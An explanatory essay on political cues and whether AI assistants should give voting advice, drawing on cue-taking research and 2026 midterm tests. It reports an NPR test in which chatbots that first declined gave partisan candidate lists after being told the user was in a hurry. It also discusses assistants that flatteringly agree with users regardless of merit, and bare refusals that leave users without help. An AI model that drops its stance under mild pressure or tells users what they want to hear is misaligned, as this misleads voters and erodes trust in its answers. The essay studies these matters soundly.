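# Should an AI assistant give political cues, and how neutral can it be?

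## What a political cue is, and when people follow one

A political cue is a signal of where someone stands on a political question. People use it in place of studying the question themselves. A voter follows a cue when she opposes a tax bill because her party does, backs a ballot measure because her newspaper endorsed it, or rejects one because an industry she distrusts paid for the campaign. The cue-giver is the party, newspaper, expert, friend or machine whose position the voter uses. Political scientists have studied human cue-givers for decades, largely to find out whether a public that knows little about policy can still vote sensibly.

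The subject of political cues now includes AI assistants. An assistant here means a general-purpose AI chatbot as the user encounters it, including the language model and the company's instructions and filters. Many people now ask assistants political questions, but people disagree about how assistants should reply. Some want them to describe the sides without giving a verdict. Others want them to advise each user based on that user's own values, or to say what the evidence supports, whichever side it favours. A fourth group would prefer many assistants with openly declared leanings. This disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on the factual question of whether people treat an assistant's answer the way they treat the position of a party or a newspaper. Research on older cue-givers gives a fairly clear idea of what to look for.

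### Why voters rely on cues

The usual explanation for why people follow political cues starts from the effort of becoming informed. Suppose that the better of two candidates would leave a voter 1,000 dollars better off, and that her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the election. Her expected gain from choosing correctly is a tenth of a cent, and reading the candidates' tax plans takes an evening. The gain is larger if she also counts the benefit to her fellow citizens, but few people will study twenty policies in that depth for any plausible gain. Learning where a trusted party stands takes almost no effort.

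People take shortcuts like this outside politics too. In a release carried by Newswise (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins gave the examples of patients who take medicine without knowing every condition under which it is harmful, and buyers who choose a house knowing almost nothing about the neighbours. The information exists, but the effort of attending to it outweighs the benefit to them. Most legislators also take a shortcut on most bills. Lupia (2004), in lecture slides titled *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, observes that legislatures face hundreds or thousands of bills and leave the fact-finding to committees, which pass it on to civil servants and experts.

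A cue works through the identity of the person or body behind it, whereas an argument offers reasons that the listener can examine whoever gave them. Most real messages, such as newspaper editorials, contain some of each, so experimenters have to take care to separate the two.

### When a listener believes a speaker

Easily obtained advice is useful only if it is good, and a voter who has not studied a question seems badly placed to judge whether it is. Lupia and McCubbins address this problem in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma* with a model of two players. A listener has to choose between two options, x and y, and does not know which is better for her. A speaker tells her that x is "better" or "worse", and he is free to lie. She is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he wants what she wants.

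In Lupia's slides, k is the probability the listener assigns to the speaker knowing which option is better, and c is the probability she assigns to their having common interests. A speaker who knows the answer and shares her interests tells the truth. One who knows it but wants the opposite outcome lies if he expects her to believe him. One who does not know says whatever he thinks will bring about the outcome he prefers, and his words carry no information about which option is better. The listener anticipates this and follows the advice only if doing so leaves her better off on average.

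Take the simplest case, in which the two options look equally good beforehand and a mistake costs the same either way. The chance that following the advice leads her to the better option is then

1/2 + k(c − 1/2).

If she is 80% sure that the speaker knows (k = 0.8) and 90% sure that he is on her side (c = 0.9), following him gives her an 82% chance of choosing well. If she is 80% sure that he knows but has no idea whose side he is on (c = 0.5), her chance falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss. It is also 50% if she is certain that he knows nothing. Lupia proves that, with no outside force at work, persuasion can occur only if k is above zero and c is above one half. So a speaker's expertise cannot persuade her if she thinks he is as likely to be against her as for her.

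Shared interests are one source of trust. The other is what Lupia and McCubbins call external forces, meaning features of the situation that change what a speaker gains by lying. They consider three:

- A penalty for lying. If a false statement costs the speaker more than he would gain from her mistake, he tells the truth even when his interests oppose hers.
- Verification. With some probability v, someone checks the claim and the listener learns the truth. If v is 60%, then even advice from a speaker with c = 1/2 leads to the better option 80% of the time.
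- Costly effort. If the speaker must pay to make his statement at all, the fact that he paid tells her how much the outcome matters to him.

These forces let people reasonably believe complete strangers. *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who enter a trial knowing neither the case nor the witnesses but still tend to believe the testimony. They have reason to, because opposing lawyers will cross-examine each witness and a prosecutor may charge a witness who lies with perjury.

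The conditions for persuasion described so far depend only on what the listener perceives, so a fraud who seems learned and friendly can meet them, while an honest expert whom nobody believes to be honest can't. In this account, persuasion is any change a speaker causes in the listener's beliefs. It enlightens her if it helps her better predict the consequences of her choice, and deceives her if it makes her predictions worse. When she knows too little to judge for herself, persuasion enlightens her only if her perceptions are correct or an outside force keeps the speaker honest.

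Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory with coin tosses. One subject, playing the voter, earned a dollar for each toss she predicted correctly, and another, the adviser, told her "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money when she was right or when she was wrong. In some trials the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification or a charge for speaking. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without details, and reports that this held across a range of experimental settings. The experiment simplifies the problem of following an expert cue, in which the voter must judge whether the adviser knows something she can't see for herself and whether he has a reason to tell her.

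The coin experiment was not about politics, so they also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 respondents. They asked whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. A fifth of the respondents heard only the question. The rest first heard that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh, a conservative, or Phil Donahue, a liberal, supported or opposed the spending. They then judged how much the host knew about the effects of building prisons and how often they agreed with him on political issues. Lupia argues that perceived knowledge and trust are the fundamental reasons a source has influence, and that a shared ideology matters because people infer agreement and knowledge from it. The experiment only partly supports this. The host was randomly assigned, but respondents' opinions of him were not, and they gave those opinions after hearing his position. Some may have credited Limbaugh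 with knowledge simply because they liked him.

### Five insurance initiatives

The best-known evidence that cues can substitute for knowledge comes from California's 1988 election. Car insurance was expensive and getting more so, the legislature was deadlocked, and five competing insurance initiatives went onto one ballot. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry. None of the five initiatives lined up with either major party, so voters lacked the most common cue, party affiliation.

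Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters at the polls and sorted them by how much they knew about the ballot initiatives and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew little about the initiatives but knew the industry's position voted very much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither often voted quite differently.

A later reanalysis of the same data found a fault in how Lupia measured knowledge. Respondents had to say which of the five initiatives would bring about each of four policies. The scale gave points for correct answers but also for leaving a wrong option blank, so a person who skipped a question could outscore one who admitted to not knowing. Simulated respondents who made a reasonable number of random guesses landed in the "high knowledge" group 56% of the time, compared with 71% of real respondents. The reanalysis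 replaced the scale with one that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each group's vote was from that of people who had both knowledge and the cue.

| Group | Scale | Prop. 100 | Prop. 101 | Prop. 103 | Prop. 104 | Prop. 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge, knew the industry's stand | original | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
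| | corrected | 8.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| High knowledge, did not know it | original | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| | corrected | 22.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 29.2 |
| Low knowledge, did not know it | original | 27.8 | 7.7 | 49.4 | 17.8 | 34.8 |
| | corrected | 31.5 | 11.1 | 35.8 | 17.8 | 35.2 |

The match is no longer near-perfect, but on all five measures, people who had the cue but little knowledge still come closest to the best-informed group. This pattern is less consistent when the threshold for "high knowledge" is raised. On Proposition 103, voters who had knowledge but no cue then come closer than those who had the cue but little knowledge.

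The survey tested whether people could match a policy to an initiative, not whether they understood what the policy would do. The cue also was not randomly assigned, so voters who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes.

I find it telling that, for California voters in 1988, the useful cue came from a group that many drivers distrusted.

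Such a driver could take an insurer's support for a measure as a reason to vote against it. The industry had strong reason to hide its preferences, and it did pass money to groups that looked like consumer organisations. But spending 65 million dollars is a very costly effort, and voters who learned who was paying could work out who expected to gain.

Cues are one kind of heuristic, or mental shortcut. In several experiments, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) found that heuristics generally made politically sophisticated people more likely to vote "correctly", meaning roughly as they would with full information, but made novices less likely to do so. This counts against the hopeful reading of the California result, since novices need shortcuts most. It still fits the model fairly well, because a cue informs only people who understand the cue-giver correctly, which takes some political knowledge.

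### Party cues

Political scientists have tested cues from parties more than cues from any other source. In a typical survey experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on a policy and tell a random half of them where the parties stand. Dozens of these experiments, and perhaps hundreds, have found that people move toward the position of the party they prefer and away from the position of the party they dislike, though the size of the effect is much less consistent than its direction.

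Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, tested whether the effect of a party cue lasts beyond the survey. In January 2021 they asked American adults about five issues: sales tax on online purchases, pensions for retired government workers, an audit of the Federal Reserve, foreign aid and single-payer health care. For each issue, they randomly selected which respondents saw the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who disagreed on all five. The cue moved opinion toward the respondent's own side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked again three days later, with 773 people completing both rounds, and found that about half of the effect remained.

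People might have remembered their first answer and repeated it. To rule this out, Tappin and Hewitt did not ask a random part of the sample for any opinions in the first round. They expected the cue's effect to fade faster in this group, but it did not. So some of the effect of a single line about two politicians lasts at least some days. The figures are probably on the high side, because Tappin and Hewitt deliberately chose issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects. The effects of arguments seem to last longer. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments with newspaper opinion pieces in which about half of the initial change remained after as much as a month.

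A bare statement of who supports what is also rather artificial to read. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, sampled 70 real news articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with party cues and one without. He showed them to representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. One possible reason is that news stories carry more information about the policy than a survey question does, and their party cues are subtler and more ambiguous. Another, which applies to most research of this kind, is that many readers already know where the parties stand on a prominent issue. They still know this when the article leaves the cue out, so for them the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder.

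The theory that people use cues as heuristics, in place of knowledge, predicts that they will rely on cues less when they know more and when they think harder. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested these predictions separately in two large experiments with American adults. Giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. Similarly, in an older survey, political awareness predicted who relied on cues, but how much people enjoyed thinking did not. Urging voters to reflect without giving them information therefore seems unlikely to make them much more independent.

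It is less clear what people do with the information. *Policy over party*, a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, a funder of the research, reports that some voters may use policy details to judge the policy, while others may search them for hints about which position suits people like themselves. In the second case, the details themselves act as a cue. The effect also varied from issue to issue. Another experiment, on taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits, suggests one reason may be that liberal and conservative policies are harder to tell apart on some issues than on others. Respondents found this hardest on taxes and easiest on unemployment benefits, and party cues influenced them more on taxes than on unemployment benefits.

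Information weakens cues, but a strong cue can also make people pay less attention to the information in front of them. In one early experiment, changing candidates' stands on issues shifted attitudes by 11 to 14% among people who saw no party label, and by only 1 to 6% among people who saw one.

When people turn against a policy because a party they dislike supports it, they may partly be following what they think is their own party's position. In *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences*, Sevenans and van Erkel (2025) ran a survey experiment in Belgium in which they told people that a party they disliked supported a policy, but not where their own party stood. Respondents shifted away from the policy, partly because they revised their guess about their own party's position, sometimes wrongly, and moved accordingly. People need very little prompting to infer other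 parties' positions from one party's.

### Newspapers that changed sides

Survey experiments can show that a cue works, but they provide little evidence about votes in a national election. The influence of newspapers outside the laboratory is hard to measure because people choose papers that already agree with them, and papers tend to follow their readers. Researchers can get around both problems when a paper suddenly changes sides, as the *Sun* did in Britain in 1997. The country's best-selling daily had been a strident supporter of the Conservatives, but it endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party on the second day of the official campaign. Three smaller papers, the *Daily Star*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, also endorsed Labour, which they had not done in 1992.

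Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, used a panel survey that interviewed the same voters four times before the switch and once after the election. Before the switch, 211 of these voters read one of the four papers and 1,382 did not. Labour's share rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among the readers and from 32.2% to 43.0% among the others, an increase 8.6 percentage points larger among the readers.

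Readers of the *Sun* were more working-class than other voters and might have been drifting to Labour anyway. Ladd and Lenz therefore compared readers with non-readers who were similar in past vote, party loyalty, ideology, class, income and many other traits. If anything, this raised the estimated effect slightly. Depending on the method, the estimates ran from 8.6 to 14.0 points for all readers, and from 12.7 to 25.7 points for the 102 people who had read one of the papers in every earlier interview. The groups are small, so the margins of error are wide and the highest estimates are somewhat doubtful. Norris and colleagues found no such effect in 1999, but their first interviews took place after the endorsements, so they would have missed any readers whom the papers persuaded at once.

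Ladd and Lenz could not separate the cue's effect on readers from that of the news coverage, because the papers changed the tone of their coverage along with their endorsement, and British tabloids endorse on the front page. The *Sun*, at least, offered few arguments about policy. Its coverage dwelt on Blair's strength as a leader and the weakness of John Major, the Conservative prime minister.

In *'It's The Sun Wot Won It'*, Reeves, Stuckler and McKee studied both the *Sun*'s endorsement of Labour in 1997 and its switch back to the Conservatives in 2010. They associate the first with about 525,000 extra votes for Labour and the second with about 550,000 for the Conservatives, each roughly 2% of the popular vote. That was far too little to change the result in 1997, when Labour won easily, but it may have mattered in 2010. Readers changed the party they supported but not their underlying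 political preferences. This is how a cue should work, by helping people choose a party based on what they already want.

The surprise may have been part of the *Sun*'s power. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang studied newspaper endorsements with a model in which voters know that papers are biased and allow for it. Suppose a left-leaning paper endorses the Democrat 90% of the time when he is the better candidate and 80% of the time when he is the worse one. A reader who starts from even odds should think, after seeing its endorsement, that the Democrat is only 53% likely to be better. If a right-leaning paper endorses the Democrat 30% of the time when he is better and 3% when he is worse, its endorsement should take her from even odds to 91%. These percentages are invented, but voters in the data followed the same pattern. Endorsements moved votes toward the recommended candidate,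 but an endorsement of a Democrat had less effect when it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. For Republicans, the pattern was reversed.

This partly answers the charge that people follow cues blindly. Readers discounted predictable advice and gave more weight to advice that went against a paper's interests or its usual lean. They could do so because they knew the papers. Following a newspaper through several elections gives a reader a reasonable idea of its lean, which a new reader lacks.

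### What to expect of a new cue-giver

These results imply that any cue-giver, human or not, should have the most influence on questions where people know little and have no party position to rely on, such as ballot measures, local offices and technical regulation. It should have less influence on well-known disputes between the parties, where most people already have both facts and cues.

An AI assistant should also have more influence if people think it knows the subject and has no stake in the answer. In the model, such a source has a high k and a c safely above one half for listeners of every party, which no party and few newspapers can achieve. Knight and Chiang's evidence suggests that an endorsement influences people more when it comes from a source with no known lean than from one known to favour that side, though a partisan source also carries extra weight when it speaks against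 its own lean. A source that people consult every day may resemble a newspaper they read regularly more than a single line in a survey, in which case one-off experiments would understate its effect.

These predictions apply whether or not the source deserves its reputation. The people who know least are the easiest to move and the least able to notice that a source is biased or knows less than it seems to. With a newspaper, people can correct some of these errors over time and with the help of its rivals. With a new cue-giver, people have no record of past endorsements to go by, and they may not know whether anyone checks its claims or penalizes it for false ones.

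## How people use assistants for politics, and how an assistant can give a cue

An assistant can influence only the people who bring political questions to it, and survey estimates of how many do vary. The best British figure comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey done for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI systems. The survey covered 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look up politics or current affairs before the election, which is 13% of all eligible voters. The 13% probably overstates how much people relied on chatbots, because only 9% of respondents named them among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, compared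 with 54% for television and 27% for newspapers.

In the United States, 8% of adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the election. Other polls give much higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves roughly 44% who sometimes do. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had looked up election information with AI.

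Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Pew asked about chatbots and one set of elections, while "AI" can also include the summaries that search engines now place above their results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. A voter who reads one about a ballot measure may not think she has asked an assistant anything.

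The local news site Fingerlakes1.com gives more detail on the Pew survey in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among adults under 50, 11% used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. This last group is about 3% of all U.S. adults, and some of them may have wanted a way to compare candidates rather than a recommendation for one.

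Other users clearly wanted an assistant to name candidates. The New Republic retells the case of a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and asked which candidates fitted his values. The conversation narrowed the governor's race to two Democrats, and in half an hour he had filled in the whole ballot. Earlier research suggests that a cue would matter most in a situation like this, because party labels do little to help a voter choose among dozens of candidates when many belong to the same party.

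### What people type

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined what users typed in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, so its findings don't depend on what people remember and will admit to in a survey. Two language models classified the messages, and Zu checked the method against human judgements. Political content appeared in 3.9% of the conversations, even under a broad definition that included drafting a complaint to a public agency or asking how a benefit works. In these conversations, people mostly wanted information, help with writing or a summary of a document. Only a small minority of the political exchanges contained an explicit opinion.

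After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump, American users did not raise politics much more often, but those who did expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme positions. Users in other countries showed no comparable change.

None of the three collections of conversations Zu used is a random sample of voters or even of chatbot users. Nearly three quarters of the conversations come from WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Most of the rest come from a website for comparing models, and a small part were conversations people chose to share by public link. People may well keep their more personal political questions out of all three.

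Zu also classified only the users' messages, so the study can't show how often an assistant's replies leaned one way. The shortage of opinions also doesn't mean that cues are rare. Someone who asks what a ballot measure would do often has no opinion yet, and people without one are the most likely to follow a cue.

Direct requests for a voting recommendation make up a tiny share of all conversations, but they can still come from millions of people. Anthropic told NPR, the American public radio network, that in one week of September 2026 about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for whom or what to vote for. This is compatible with Pew's figures, which imply that about 6% of chatbot users wanted suggestions on how to choose. If each of them asked once in 300 conversations, such requests would make up 0.02% of the total.

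### Errors before the midterms

Journalists tested assistants heavily in the weeks before the vote. For the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every U.S. county, and collected more than 3,000 guides. The chatbot left out the address's congressional district in 48% of cases. When it gave a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so it suggested candidates who were not on the voter's ballot. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

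Some of the errors came from websites that AI tools had helped write. For one county in Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a small site whose owner told the *Post*, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." In such cases, a user who thinks the assistant is knowledgeable may be relying on an uninformed stranger.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports two further tests (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). In one, a consulting firm working for a nonprofit put real voters' questions to seven chatbots in October. It found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic, whose assistant Claude did worst, objected that the researchers had reached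 it partly through a channel for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two channels and found similar answers.

In the other test, NPR asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York races while posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first. NPR then said the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but no chatbot gave one to the independent.

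The two voters who could most easily have relied on party labels therefore got lists, while the voter with the least to guide them got none. If real conversations follow this pattern, many recommendations will repeat what voters could already infer from party labels. But NPR used only a few prompts in one state, and OpenAI complained that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not resemble ordinary use.

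### Do people end up worse informed?

How much an assistant's errors matter depends on what voters would have done without it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. He added that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over an AI tool, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

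Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with internet search. They asked 1,147 British participants how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Researching the topics raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. This effect was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of search changed it by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search group.

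Participants who researched a topic also came to agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again to the same extent with either tool. In another experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs compared with the ordinary version.

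These results are reassuring about widely discussed issues, on which both the web and a model's training data contain plenty of good material. They are less reassuring about the details of a particular voter's ballot, such as her congressional district and its candidates, which the *Post* found chatbots often got wrong. The experiment also compared chatbots with traditional search, which is disappearing because most search engines now show AI summaries. And it measured belief in facts and general views on issues, not votes, so two sources that inform people equally well about immigration can still lead them to vote for different candidates.

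### Six ways to give a cue

Suppose Dana rents a flat in a city that is about to vote on Measure K, which would cap yearly rent increases at 3%. Her rent has just gone up. She asks an assistant whether Measure K is a good idea.

The assistant might answer that the cap is a bad idea because it would discourage building. This is an explicit verdict, and like a newspaper editorial, it tells Dana where the source stands and why. The assistant might instead recommend that she vote yes, since she rents and has said that she wants to stay in the neighbourhood. It can recommend this without judging whether the cap would be good for the city. The advice depends on what Dana has said about herself, and her landlord could ask the same assistant and get the opposite advice. If she then tells her friends that the assistant supports Measure K, they will get a cue that the assistant didn't give.

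An assistant that states no position can still suggest one through its choice and order of facts. It might report that caps help existing tenants stay in their homes, and then that they reduce the number of homes for rent. Even if both are true, Dana may think the first one, or the one with more studies behind it, matters more. The facts can also include other people's cues. If the assistant mentions that the landlords' association is paying for the campaign against the measure, it gives Dana the kind of information that helped Californians vote on insurance initiatives in 1988. If it instead mentions that the city's chief economist opposes the measure, it probably moves her the other way.

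Wording can have a similar effect. "Tenant protection" and "price control" both describe the cap, but each is the phrase a different campaign would choose. A reader who follows housing politics will recognize whose phrase it is and infer a stand from it. If Dana doesn't recognize it, the phrase may still affect how she thinks about the measure, but she won't learn from it where anyone stands.

Dana might also write that a cap seems only fair to her, and the assistant might reply that she is right. This feels like confirmation from a well-read source that reached the same conclusion independently. How much the agreement should count depends on what the assistant would have told her landlord. If it agrees with users almost as readily when they are wrong as when they are right, its agreement should barely raise her confidence, like an endorsement from a predictable newspaper. Dana sees only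 her own conversations, so unlike a regular newspaper reader, she can't easily find out how readily the assistant agrees with other people.

Finally, the assistant might decline to take a side and describe each campaign's case. This still suggests to Dana that informed people disagree on the question. An economist who thinks the evidence against rent caps is conclusive would call that suggestion mistaken. The suggestion is stronger if the assistant gives definite answers to other policy questions, because the contrast implies that those are settled and this one is open. If the assistant refuses without describing either case, she might think that the subject is improper, or merely that the company is nervous about elections.

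### Whether people have reason to trust it

In Lupia and McCubbins's model, Dana will follow the assistant's advice only if she thinks it may know the answer and is more likely to be on her side than against her. People who already use assistants for politics tend to think well of them on both counts. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate and 62% found them politically neutral. Those who did see a bias were divided over whether it leaned left or right.

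The wider public is more doubtful. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 49% of American adults had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable. In the Verasight poll, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterms. Even among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026).

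People may follow an assistant even if they doubt its accuracy. If Dana thinks there is only a 50% chance that it can identify which vote is better for her, but is 90% sure that it acts in her interests, following it raises her chance of choosing well from 50% to 70%. The impression that an assistant has no stake in the answer may therefore matter more than its reputation for accuracy. That impression can be wrong. For example, a company that runs assistants would have a stake in a ballot measure to tax data centres, and a user would struggle to tell whether this had affected the answer.

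Outside forces can make a speaker trustworthy even when his interests are doubtful, but they constrain an assistant less than they constrain a newspaper or a trial witness. An assistant can answer with almost no effort or expense, so the fact that it answers is no evidence of how much the outcome matters to anyone. Also, usually only Dana sees what the assistant told her about Measure K, whereas rival papers and campaigns can read a newspaper's endorsement and attack it.

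A voter can't easily check an assistant's answer by asking a neighbour to try the same question, because the neighbour may get a different reply, as the title of Hsu's article indicates (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a poll of 1,501 American adults in which more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Many voters also use the assistant itself to check claims they have met elsewhere, as 71% of Pew's election users did.

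Journalists and researchers outside the companies do check some of the assistants' answers, and their findings can lead to changes. After the *Post* contacted the companies about the voter guides, Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from making them, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responds to such requests. This pressure works best on errors that anyone can confirm, such as a Senate race that does not exist, and less well on a slanted choice of facts about Measure K, because testers would first have to agree on what a fair answer looks like.

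## First view: describe the sides and keep back a verdict

On this view, an assistant should help people think about a contested political question without telling them what to conclude. A question is contested if informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. When Dana asks about Measure K, the assistant should explain what the rent cap would do, present each campaign's case in terms its own supporters would accept, and leave the verdict to her. The large AI companies hold roughly this view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and commits the company to keeping it objective by default.

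Reticence means declining to give a verdict while still helping with the question. People easily confuse it with refusing to talk about politics, partly because researchers use "refusal" for both. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it describes both sides at length. But a user who gets only an apology is much worse off than one who gets a full account of the dispute, so the apology needs its own name, such as "bare refusal". The table shows how three assistants might answer the same question.

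| Kind of answer | Reply to "Should abortion be legal?" |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I can't help with political topics. Official sources may have the information you need. |
| Reticent answer | People disagree mainly about the moral status of the fetus and about what the law may require of a pregnant woman. Many who want a ban hold that a human life begins at conception and deserves the same protection as any other, even when the pregnancy is unwanted or hard. Many who want abortion to be legal hold that an early fetus is not yet a person, or that the law should not force a woman to stay pregnant even if it is. Many others would allow abortion early in pregnancy, or after rape, or when the woman's health is in danger. Laws range from near-total bans to very few limits. I can set out either case in full or explain the law where you live. |
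| Verdict | Yes, at least in the early months, because a woman's claim over her own body outweighs the interests of a fetus that cannot yet feel anything. (An assistant with the opposite view might answer: No, except to save the woman's life, because the law should protect every human being from conception.) |

The reticent answer still involves some judgement. It uses the word "fetus", where opponents of abortion often write "unborn child", and it gives a sentence to people in the middle, whom campaigners on both sides may think confused. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding check on such descriptions, the Ideological Turing Test. A person passes it by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold the view can't tell that he disagrees with them. By this standard, a committed opponent of abortion should be able to believe that a fellow opponent wrote the sentence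 about a ban.

### Why keep back the verdict

The first reason is scale. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users, according to Timoneda, though they count them differently. To use invented figures, suppose 50,000 voters in Dana's city ask for advice about Measure K, and the advice changes the votes of 4% of them. If each voter asks a different friend, and the friends are as likely to favour the cap as to oppose it, about 1,000 votes will move each way, typically with a difference of a few dozen. If they all ask one assistant and it advises a "no" vote, all 2,000 votes will move to "no", which shifts the margin by 4,000. Real friends' advice wouldn't cancel out so neatly, because friends in the same city read the same news. But the argument holds even if the assistant is careful and means well, because any mistake in its verdict reaches everyone who asks.

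If a reticent assistant explains the case for the cap badly, that mistake reaches all 50,000 people too. The large audience is therefore a reason for reticence only if a poor description influences people less than a verdict would, which seems likely but is not certain.

A second reason is the user's independence of mind. OpenAI (2025) gives this reason in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, calling the forming of opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Someone who has worked through the case for a rent cap can defend her opinion and notice when a new fact should change it, without having to ask the assistant again. Defenders of reticence can argue that relying on an assistant differs from taking opinions from parties and newspapers, as voters have always done. People usually know what a party wants and hear from several parties at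 once, whereas one assistant may answer all of a person's political questions without any apparent agenda. A full but reticent answer might also make people less dependent on party cues, as policy information did in Tappin and McKay's experiments.

Reticence also protects trust across parties. Suppose a user asks whether a school bond would raise her taxes, and she is 90% sure that the assistant knows and 80% sure that it is on her side. In Lupia's model, she has a 77% chance of being right if she believes the answer. If the assistant had already told her that she was wrong about abortion, and she concluded that it was as likely to be against her as for her, her chance would fall to 50%. That is no better than guessing, so she would have no reason to believe its answer about the bond. Real users probably separate facts from politics better than this, but an assistant that gave verdicts on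 abortion and guns would still risk losing part of the public's trust in its factual answers.

### Civil servants, librarians and broadcasters

Several professions already work this way. British civil servants must be equally committed to serving whichever party wins, which would be difficult if the opposition knew them as campaigners. Librarians help a reader find books for and against a proposal without telling her which ones to believe.

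Broadcasters offer the closest parallel, because a few of them speak to millions of people. The Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, requires "due impartiality" on matters of political controversy and forbids the company that holds the licence from using its programmes to express its own opinions on them. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. Some presenters may give their own opinions outside the news if the programme or a linked one adequately represents other views. British newspapers have no such duty, so the *Sun* could tell its readers to vote Labour in 1997. An assistant run by one of a handful of companies arguably resembles a national broadcaster more than it resembles one newspaper among many.

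These parallels only partly support reticence. Civil servants keep their opinions from the public but owe ministers frank advice in private, and an assistant's conversations are private, so an assistant modelled on them might advise each user on how to achieve her own aims. Ofcom can also watch a programme and fine the broadcaster, so a broadcaster's promise of impartiality is much easier to check than an AI company's.

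### What the companies have written

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinion and offer to present several perspectives. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, it should write one, because making a case on request is different from volunteering a verdict.

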